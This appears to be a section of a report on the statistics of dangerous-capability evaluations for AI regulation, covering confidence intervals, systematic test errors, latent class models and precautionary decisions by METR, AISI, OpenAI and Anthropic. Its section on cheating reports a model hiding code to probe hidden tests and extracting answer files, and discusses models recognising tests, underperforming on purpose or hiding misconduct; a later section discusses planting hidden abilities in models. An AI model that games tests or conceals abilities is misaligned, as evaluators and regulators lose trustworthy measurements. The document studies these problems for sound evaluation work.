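Results from repeated runs on one task are often more strongly correlated than results from different questions about one passage. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The typical correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744, so a model's 495 runs gave about as much information as single runs on 124 independent problems, compared with 99 if each problem had been run once. Repetition added little because, on average,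 models passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repetition of the questions would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. For the median model, that means removing about a quarter of the variance, compared with up to two thirds in Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly. Zhou and colleagues caution that they measured one benchmark at one temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and that higher temperatures could make repetition more useful.

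Lowering the temperature makes repeated runs produce more similar results, but it doesn't make the test more precise. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, a model at a temperature of zero either always passes or always fails each question. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions, which repeating the test can't reduce.

The value of repeated runs also depends on what the score is supposed to show. If a law sets a cutoff for one fixed list of tasks, the choice of tasks adds no chance variation, and repeated runs are what a tester needs. If the cutoff covers similar tasks in general, she needs new tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent made the interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed list. A capability trigger seems to need the interval for new problems,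 since an attacker won't keep to the tasks in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, proposes models that estimate the different sources of variance separately, along with the difficulty of each question.

### When a model never succeeds

Tests of dangerous abilities often produce no successes. The standard error formula is useless in that case because it gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester were certain that the model could never succeed.

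Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on this formula are also too narrow for small tests with other scores. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend methods that are no harder to use, such as the Wilson interval. For small tests with related questions, Miller's correction did not give accurate intervals. The only method they tried that did was a Bayesian model that included the groups of related questions.

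For a clean result, the exact calculation is short. A model that succeeds with probability p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When a model fails every run of a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26% for 10 runs, 5% for 59 runs and 1% for 299 runs. A developer whose model fails all 10 runs can rule out success rates above 26%, in the sense that a model with such a rate would fail every run less than 5% of the time. The developer can't conclude that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 26%, because that would also require a prior probability.

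A low success rate can still be dangerous. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. Yet 50 failures in a row during testing would not rule out a 5% success rate. If all the test runs used the same task, they also provide very little evidence about other tasks.

If the trigger is whether a model can do a task at all, a success is more informative than a failure, because one genuine success shows that it can. Most errors are then misses, in which the test fails to detect a capability the model has. For example, a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten runs of a test about 35% of the time.

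### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

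The success rate appears to have doubled, but the exact 95% intervals are about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37, meaning that if the two versions were equally capable and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed 40 to 50 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 30% to 60%.

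A trigger based on such a test could easily treat the two versions differently by chance. Suppose it applies to models that complete the attack in at least five of ten attempts. It would apply to the newer version but not the earlier one. If both had a true success rate of 45%, the trigger would have about a 50% chance of applying to each, and it would treat them differently about half the time.

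AISI had other evidence that the newer version was stronger. It completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI doesn't say how many attempts the earlier version made at that simulation. If it was also ten, the p-value for that gap would be 0.21. Together, the two gaps are stronger evidence of a real improvement than either is alone, but they are still far from conclusive.

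Ten attempts were enough to show that even the earlier version could sometimes take over a weakly defended network by itself, since it completed the attack three times. A trigger based only on this ability would have applied to both versions, regardless of the difference between 3 and 6 complete attacks.

### How long a task a model can manage

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI models by their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finds where the curve crosses 50%.

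For an early version of Mythos Preview, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If a safety framework set its cutoff at 10 hours, or at 40 hours (a working week), this result couldn't show which side the model was on. AISI calculates from METR's data that the time horizon for 80% success has doubled about every 4.2 months. At that pace, the interval from 8.5 to 55 hours covers about 11 months of progress.

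The interval is wide mainly because METR has few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its test would take a person 16 hours or more. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, and refitting the curve each time. METR (2026) calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, and says it often changes estimates by a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7 when METR left out public tasks. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks.

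Adding tasks to a test reduces chance variation in its scores. When METR (2026) enlarged its test, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper limit of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

The intervals still don't account for errors in the task lengths. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. METR's rough calculation suggests that correcting for such errors could reduce the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A framework that used METR's interval to set a safety margin would therefore rely on too narrow a range.

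AISI's own set of cyber tasks has the same shortage, with only six that take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If the six are a random sample of such tasks, the formula for a clean result can be reversed to give a lower limit, at 95% confidence, of 0.05^(1/6), or 61%, for the share of similar tasks it can solve. More runs on the same six tasks would not raise that limit.

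### Several tests at once

A developer usually tests a model for more than one dangerous ability, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If ten independent tests each have a false alarm rate of 5%, a harmless model has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^10). In the earlier example of 100 models, the compute trigger sent 18 harmless models for evaluation, and ten such tests would wrongly flag about 7 of them.

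Real tests are seldom independent, because a model that is good at programming may do well on tests of both cyberattack and AI research. When the results tend to agree, the overall false alarm rate is usually below 40%. The rate would be 5% if all ten tests always gave the same verdict.

The simplest way to control the overall false alarm rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. Holding each of the ten tests to 0.5% keeps the overall rate at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The correction also increases misses. For the invented test in which harmless models average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, the cutoff rises from 1.645 to 2.58, and the miss rate doubles from 36% to 72%. If the spread of scores were entirely due to chance, the developer could bring the miss rate back to 36% by using slightly more than twice as many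 independent questions in every test.

Corrections are most useful when someone searches many results for a difference worth reporting. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software tool for comparing models, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction. Corrections are similarly useful when a developer runs ten tests and reports the most favourable result.

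The case for correction is much weaker when each test has its own consequences. If a high biology score leads to safeguards against biological misuse, and a high cyber score leads to separate ones against hacking, running a cyber test doesn't change how bad a miss or a false alarm is in biology. With a 10% base rate, and a miss counted as 50 and a false alarm as 1, correcting for ten tests would raise each test's expected loss from 1.85 to 3.59 per model. The regulator would have fewer false alarms but more misses, which she considers far worse.

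## Test errors that a larger test does not remove

More questions reduce the chance variation in a score, but they don't correct an error that affects every question in the same way. Suppose a trigger catches models that score at least 50%, and a model could answer 55% of the questions correctly but scores only 45% because of flaws in the test. The trigger misses the model 82% of the time with 100 questions, 98% with 400 and almost always with 1,600. Without the flaws, the miss rate would fall from 13% to almost nothing over the same range.

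Errors of this kind are systematic, and they can push a score in either direction.

| Source of error | Effect on the score | Likely mistake by a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Miss |
| Tasks that reject correct answers | Too low | Miss |
| Test material seen in training | Too high | False alarm |
| Cheating by the model | Too low if testers count it as failure, too high if they count it as success | Either |
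| A model that recognises the test | Either | Either |
| A gap between the test and real harm | Either | Either |

A regulator can seldom correct for these errors by moving the cutoff, because their size is seldom known and usually differs between models. If a test were known to take ten points off every model's score, the regulator could lower the cutoff by ten points.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to try to draw out a model's full ability. If they do this badly, the score will be too low, however good the tasks are. For example, a model given no way to run code will fail every task that requires it.

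How much of a model's ability testers can bring out also depends on what the developer gives them. For a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software. A tester with only a model's public version may record a refusal as a failure, even though someone who got around the refusal could still use the ability.

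Elicitation can also improve after the test, so a score from the week of release may understate what the same model can do a year later, when users have better tools.

Weak elicitation does the most damage when it lowers the scores of dangerous models more than those of harmless ones, which seems likely because dangerous models have more ability to draw out. Like the strict marking described earlier, it then raises the miss rate without changing the false alarm rate, so a regulator who checked only harmless models would not detect it. If it lowers the scores of dangerous models in the invented test by half a point, a cutoff of 1.645 misses 56% of them instead of 36%.

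### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has had two simultaneous systematic errors that push its scores in opposite directions. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software. For each problem, the model reads a description and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it passes. OpenAI built this version in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an older benchmark, and three experts reviewed each candidate problem.

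OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained after that review. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

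These 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark. If all the others were sound, a programmer who solved every problem correctly could score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed. A model that could solve 55% of the problems would score about 46% if the faults were spread evenly. Adding more problems from the same source would not help, because a similar share of them would presumably be faulty.

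The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to pass. The audit would also miss most tests that accept wrong solutions, because those would mostly belong to problems that o3 passed, which OpenAI did not audit.

The second error arises because the problems and their solutions are public, so a model may have read them during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced the original human solution, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. This method probably misses some cases, since a model may remember an answer that 15 turns of questions don't bring out.

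GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks, worth about six points on the benchmark, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its chain of thought mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not ask for. The model may have guessed some of the solutions, and memory may also have helped it with fair tasks, so the effect of memory on the score could be smaller or larger than six points.

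Faulty tests could therefore take up to 16 points off a score, while memorization adds an unknown number. A regulator can't assume that these errors cancel out, or even tell whether a particular model's score is too high or too low. Private tasks, which OpenAI recommends, would reduce memorization, but outsiders would find it harder to check them for faults.

### Cheating and test recognition

A model can also pass a task without solving it. METR counts this as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

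METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depends mostly on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

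An estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. An estimate of 270 hours would mean it could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. If a safety framework set its cutoff at 50 hours, the model would be over the cutoff under two of the three treatments, but not under the one METR normally uses.

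Each way of scoring these attempts rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting them as failures assumes it would never have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it always would have. Discarding them assumes it would have succeeded about as often as it did on comparable attempts, and leaves METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow each interval but wouldn't show which assumption is right. Rerunning the same tasks with the loopholes closed would be more useful.

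METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement seems reasonable, but METR did not reach it by comparing a measured time horizon with a cutoff. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

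Counting cheating as failure can hide a different ability. Finding a way to read hidden test files takes some hacking skills, so a model marked as failing a programming task for doing this may have shown evidence of a cyber capability.

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. This makes its score harder to interpret, although it does not show that recognising the test changed the score. A model that detects a test may follow rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or look harder for loopholes. It could also score badly on purpose, which would cause misses however many tasks the test contained.

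Recognition affects tests of behaviour as well as tests of ability. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misconduct was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR might become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result is very weak evidence of safety if an unsafe model that hides its misconduct would produce one almost as often as a safe model.

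### From test scores to real harm

Even an accurate measure of ability may be a poor measure of danger. By 2025, leading language models outscored experts on some biology benchmarks, raising concern that they could help novices make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in a real laboratory, that tested whether such scores translated into practical help.

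The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little experience of biology, and lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but their only instruction was safety training and four hours on how to use language models.

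Only 4 people in the language model group (5.2%) and 5 in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The language model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the language model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The language model group also got further through the work and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

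Part of this uncertainty is sampling error. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger trial would narrow the interval but would not settle whether novices in a laboratory are the right people to study.

Participants often struggled to get good help from the models. In the cloning task, the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials, which a novice may not recognise as mistakes. Four in ten never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Benchmarks measure none of this, because experts write the questions in precise technical terms and no novice has to carry out the answers.

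High benchmark scores in mid-2025 would therefore probably have caused false alarms for a trigger meant to catch models that greatly help *novices*. The conclusion is much weaker for skilled users, who can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The models were also from mid-2025, and even for them the interval includes a doubling of the success rate. On the other hand, the trial left out some real obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

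The trial also shows that a tester has to decide which users the score should represent. If a law is concerned with novices, a score that reflects everything an expert can get from a model may be too high. A score based on what novices managed in eight weeks would be too low for a law concerned with trained biologists.

### Error rates without a reference standard

To calculate a trigger's miss rate, regulators would first have to know which models are dangerous. A model may have a dangerous ability even if it fails every test run, so the models known to be dangerous are mostly ones that some test has already caught. A miss rate based on those models alone would be too low because it would leave out dangerous models that no test caught.

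Medicine has the same problem, because doctors often can't be certain who has a disease. Walter and Irwig noted that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests had no well-defined "gold standard", a reference test that researchers treat as correct. Even a reference test is usually wrong about some patients, so comparing a new test with it gives only an "apparent" miss rate, which can be well below the true one.

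Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, re-estimates the miss rate of a widely used rapid test for COVID-19. In the study behind the test's emergency authorisation, it missed 15.4% of the infections that a laboratory (PCR) test had found. But the PCR test also misses some infections, because a swab may pick up no virus from an infected person. The rapid test is likely to miss those infections too, since it uses the same kind of swab. Assuming the PCR test detects 90% of infections and has no false positives, Obradović calculated that the rapid test had actually missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections in the same data.

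### Bounds on the miss rate

The same method works for an AI trigger. Suppose an institute gives 1,000 models both a quick test and a thorough evaluation. The thorough evaluation classifies 80 models as dangerous and clears the other 920. The quick test flags 72 of the 80, an apparent miss rate of 10%, and also flags 40 of the 920.

Now suppose the thorough evaluation has no false alarms but catches only 80% of dangerous models. Then there are 100 dangerous models, and 20 of them are among the 920 it cleared. The quick test's error rates depend on how many of those 20 it flagged, which nobody can observe.

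| Hidden dangerous models that the quick test flags | True miss rate | True false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 8% | 2.2% |
| 18 | 10% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 3.3% |
| None | 28% | 4.4% |

Every row produces the same test results, so testing more models the same way would not narrow the range of 8% to 28%. Obradović proved that bounds calculated this way are the tightest possible unless we assume something about how the two tests' errors are related.

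One such assumption, which often seems reasonable, is that the quick test misses at least half of the dangerous models that the thorough evaluation missed. Under that assumption, it flags no more than 10 of the 20, so its true miss rate is between 18% and 28%, and the apparent rate of 10% is too low.

The range is wide enough to change a regulator's decision. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, using the quick test alone has an expected loss of 0.42 per model at one end of the range and 1.44 at the other. Regulating every model without a test has an expected loss of 0.90. The same results could therefore come from a test well worth using or from one that is worse than regulating every model.

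The method also requires some knowledge of the thorough evaluation's error rates. If the institute knows only that the evaluation catches between 60% and 90% of dangerous models, the quick test's miss rate could be anywhere from 7% to 46%. Measuring the evaluation against a third test would require some knowledge of that test's error rates too. Doctors can sometimes check a test's results with an autopsy or a biopsy, but there is no comparable way to find out what an AI model could have done.

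### Latent class models

Another approach doesn't require knowing either test's error rate in advance. It treats the true condition as a hidden, or "latent", class and estimates both error rates, along with how common the condition is, from the pattern of agreement between the tests.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing who has the condition, by giving both tests to two populations. The six unknowns are a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each test, and a base rate for each population. Each person is positive on both tests, negative on both, or positive on only the first or only the second. The shares of these four results add to 100%, so each population provides three independent numbers. Two populations provide six, which is enough to solve for the six unknowns.

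Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The estimated base rates were 2.7% in the school district and 72% at the sanatorium. The newer test had an estimated false alarm rate of 1.6% and a miss rate of 3.1%. As a check, researchers had also given it to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, and it missed 3.3% of them. This agreement is encouraging, though the check came from the same earlier study as the sanatorium data.

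The calculation depends on three main assumptions:

- The base rates in the two populations differ.
- Each test has the same error rates in both populations.
- The tests make their errors independently, so among people who have the disease, one test is no more likely to miss somebody whom the other has missed.

A regulator could easily meet the first assumption, that dangerous models are more common in one group than the other, by comparing models above and below a compute threshold. The second, that each test has the same error rates in both groups, is doubtful for AI because dangerous models below the threshold may be less capable and so easier to miss. The third, that the two tests make errors independently, is the most serious problem. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But both tests in their own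 example rely on the body's reaction to the same substance, and Obradović cites an argument that such tests may tend to make the same mistakes.

Two AI tests often miss the same dangerous models. They may use the same software and similar prompts, or both may leave out a tool that the model needs. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 models, the quick test also can't distinguish the 20 dangerous models missed by the thorough evaluation from harmless ones. The quick test then flags about 4% of those 20, the same rate as for harmless models, so its true miss rate is 27%. If the institute applied Hui and Walter's method to two populations with this pattern, it would estimate that the quick test misses 10% of dangerous models and that the thorough evaluation misses none, although the thorough evaluation actually misses 20%.

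The estimates are wrong because the latent class contains only the dangerous models that the tests can detect. The calculation counts the other 20 dangerous models as harmless. It fits the data perfectly, so neither testing more models nor checking the fit statistically would reveal the mistake.

Adding more tests doesn't necessarily help. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated studies in which 500 patients took five tests. Four, modelled on blood tests, tended to miss the same infected patients. The fifth, modelled on a laboratory culture, made errors independently of the others. When the analysis wrongly assumed that all five tests made errors independently, it overestimated the culture's false alarm rate. The 95% intervals for that rate contained the true value in only 8% of the simulated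 studies.

The analysis misjudged the culture, the one test that didn't tend to miss the same infections as the others, probably because the four similar tests outnumbered it. When the culture correctly identified an infection that all four had missed, the analysis tended to count the result as a false alarm. An AI regulator with four question-based tests and one realistic exercise could make the same mistake and conclude that the exercise was unreliable.

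Statisticians can allow for related errors if they know which tests are related. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found that models with the correct relationships varied in performance but did much better than models that assumed independence. They also found that the usual checks do not reliably show which tests are related.

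Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, advise against using the approach in practice, because its estimates have no basis if the tests' errors are related. Keddie and colleagues are more favourable. In their simulations, even wrongly assuming the errors were unrelated was much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect, and they recommend allowing for related errors whenever these are possible.

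For AI triggers, Pepe and Janes's caution seems right for now. Hui and Walter had results for 1,877 people, but Kumar and Manning counted only about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and several models from one company may share the same weaknesses. Bounds give a less precise answer, but a regulator can see how much of that answer depends on her assumptions about the reference test.

### Models with a planted ability

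A partial solution is to create models that are known to have or lack a particular ability. One team trains some models to have the ability without showing it in ordinary use, and leaves others without it. A second team then tests all the models without knowing which are which. The results give a miss rate and a false alarm rate directly, and can reveal a blind spot that several tests share.

Knowing the true condition in even a small number of cases can greatly improve estimates of tests' error rates. According to an NIH summary of two studies by the statisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd, the first found that it was nearly impossible to tell from test results which of several rival assumptions about how tests' errors are related was right, even though the assumptions led to different error rates. The second found that when the true condition was known in a small percentage of cases, the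 estimates depended little on those assumptions.

But that result can't simply carry over to AI. In a medical study, the patients whose condition is known can be a sample of the study's patients, whereas models with a planted ability are not a sample of the models that a law covers. If testers find the ability in 20 out of 20 such models, they can rule out a miss rate above 14% at 95% confidence, but only for models made in the same way.

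Abilities that go unnoticed in ordinary models may be harder to find than planted ones. A team that plants an ability can hide it only in ways it has thought of, and the training may leave traces that help the testers. The team would probably also plant a harmless substitute, since training a model to help with a real weapon would create the danger the test is meant to detect. Finding the substitute doesn't prove that the testers would find the real ability, or that the real ability would help anyone cause harm outside a test.

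Testers learn more from failing this kind of check than from passing it. If they miss a planted ability, they know their procedure can miss one, and they can try to find out why. Even if they find them all, they still don't know the miss rate for ordinary models.

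## Decisions when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

A developer usually has to decide on safeguards for a new model before anyone knows how often the tests miss a dangerous ability. If the results are unclear, the decision depends on the developer's default assumption. It will keep safeguards on if it presumes the model is dangerous, but not if it presumes the model is harmless.

Under the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP has to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, while the Commission has to make the case for designating a model below that threshold.

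### Reversing the test

The usual statistical test starts from the hypothesis that an AI model is harmless and caps the rate of false alarms. In the invented test, where harmless models average 0 and dangerous ones 2, a 5% cap gives a cutoff of 1.645. The reversed test starts from the hypothesis that the model is dangerous and caps misses at 5%. It clears only models that score below 0.355, because only 5% of dangerous models score that low. The table compares the two tests, assuming 10% of models are dangerous.

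| | Presumed harmless (cutoff 1.645) | Presumed dangerous (cutoff 0.355) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 5% | 36% |
| Miss rate | 36% | 5% |
| Chance that a caught model is dangerous | 59% | 23% |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 4% | 0.9% |

The two tests give the same result for every model that scores above 1.645 or below 0.355. They give different results for models that score in between, which make up 31% of harmless models and 31% of dangerous ones. A score of exactly 1 is equally likely in both groups, so it is not evidence either way, and the presumption alone determines whether the regulator acts.

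The presumption matters less when the test separates the two groups better. If the two averages were 3.3 standard deviations apart, the cutoffs would coincide. If they were only one standard deviation apart, 69% of the models in each group would fall in the disputed range.

Presuming danger is no more neutral than presuming harmlessness, because either presumption stands in for a judgement about how common dangerous models are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 10% of models are dangerous, the reversed test is the best rule when a miss is about 33 times as bad as a false alarm, and the usual test is best when it is about 2.5 times as bad. When a miss is 50 times as bad, the reversed test has an expected loss of 0.58 per model (counting a false alarm as 1), close to the minimum of 0.56, while the usual test has a loss of 1.85. But if only 1% of models are dangerous, a miss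 has to be about 360 times as bad before the reversed test is best.

### Non-inferiority trials

Medical researchers reverse the test when they want to show that a new drug, which may be cheaper or have fewer side effects, is not much worse than the standard one. In these non-inferiority trials, they start with the hypothesis that the new drug is worse by at least some margin, fixed in advance, and must produce evidence against it.

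Suppose the standard drug cures 80% of patients, the margin is 10 percentage points, and the new drug cures 78% in the trial. With 500 patients in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 points worse to 3 points better, so the new drug passes. With 100 in each group, the interval runs from 13 points worse to 9 points better, so the drug fails even though the estimated difference is the same. A small trial therefore hurts the party seeking approval, whereas under the usual presumption a small test of an AI model helps the developer.

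The reversed test gives no such protection against a badly run trial. If many patients in both groups forget to take their pills, the cure rates move closer together and a worse drug can look equivalent. Weak elicitation can similarly make a dangerous model look safe. If it takes half a point off the scores of dangerous models in the invented test, the miss rate at a cutoff of 0.355 rises from 5% to 13%. Medical researchers sometimes add a placebo group to check that their trial could have detected a difference. A model with a planted ability could serve the same purpose in an AI test.

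OpenAI ran a test similar to a non-inferiority trial on ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes quizzes that people with no background in biology took on producing anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin. The average score on the abrin quiz was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the anthrax quiz, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it.

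OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect exceeded 0.6 standard deviations, which it called a large effect. The p-values were 0.95 and 0.99, and it concluded that the agent did not have a large effect. Failing to find a large effect doesn't show that there is none, so OpenAI should have tested in the other direction, starting from the assumption that the effect was at least 0.6. That test gives p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, which are evidence against an effect that large, so OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable.

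A smaller effect is still possible. The reported intervals imply that the agent could have changed the average abrin score by anything from about −3 to 15 points. OpenAI did not explain how much a rise of that size would help an attacker, so it's hard to judge whether 0.6 was a sensible margin. The participants also used a version with safeguards, so the trial tested whether novices could get help from the product and shows little about what the underlying model could do.

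### Two precautionary decisions in biology

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risk, includes a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which are meant to make it harder to steal a model's weights or misuse the model for catastrophic harm. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing these protections when its newest model did not yet need them, and first used them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

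Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers a wide range of biological tests on Claude Opus 4, including trials of how much it helped people with acquiring biological weapons, probing by experts, virology questions, and tasks on evading the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the level of help that ASL-3 is meant to guard against, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. According to the same card, it released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the lower ASL-2 standard, so the procedure could still lead to different safeguards for two new models.

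OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent two months later. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High.

The test results were mixed. The agent beat the 80th-percentile expert on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, but scored below the median expert on finding errors in published lab procedures. On ten hard biology questions that mostly required searching the literature, it got four right, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought that it could greatly help graduate students, but that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills. They also found mistakes that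 could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI gave no formula for combining these results. It followed a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group, and its main reason was that earlier models were already close to High. Each recent improvement looked minor by itself, but several together could put a model over the threshold.

Non-inferiority trials have the same problem when researchers compare each new drug with the last one approved. If every drug may be slightly worse than its predecessor, the fifth can be much worse than the first. Likewise, if five successive AI models each improve on the last by 0.3 standard deviations, the fifth is 1.5 standard deviations above the starting point, even if no single step was large enough for a test to detect. Comparing every model with one fixed reference avoids this. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company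 used a comparison of this general kind in July 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the judgement about the earlier model was right.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published confidence intervals for some test scores and warned that they could be too narrow, but it did not estimate how often its way of classifying models would be wrong. In the same document, it did choose an error rate for one of the agent's safeguards, a filter that picks out conversations about biology for closer inspection. OpenAI set the filter's cutoff to catch at least 95% of these conversations. In testing it caught 96%, and about a quarter of the conversations it flagged were not about biology. This is the reversed test, which caps misses at 5% and accepts whatever rate of false alarms results. OpenAI could do this because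 it had many labelled conversations, and nobody has a comparable supply of models whose dangerous abilities are known.

### From "High" to "Critical" in cybersecurity

OpenAI used a clearer rule for its first precautionary decision in cybersecurity than for its decisions in biology. A model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), each past incident of severe harm had required attackers to find advanced exploits, carry out an attack from start to finish, and operate consistently. OpenAI had a test with a cutoff for each of these three skills, and considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

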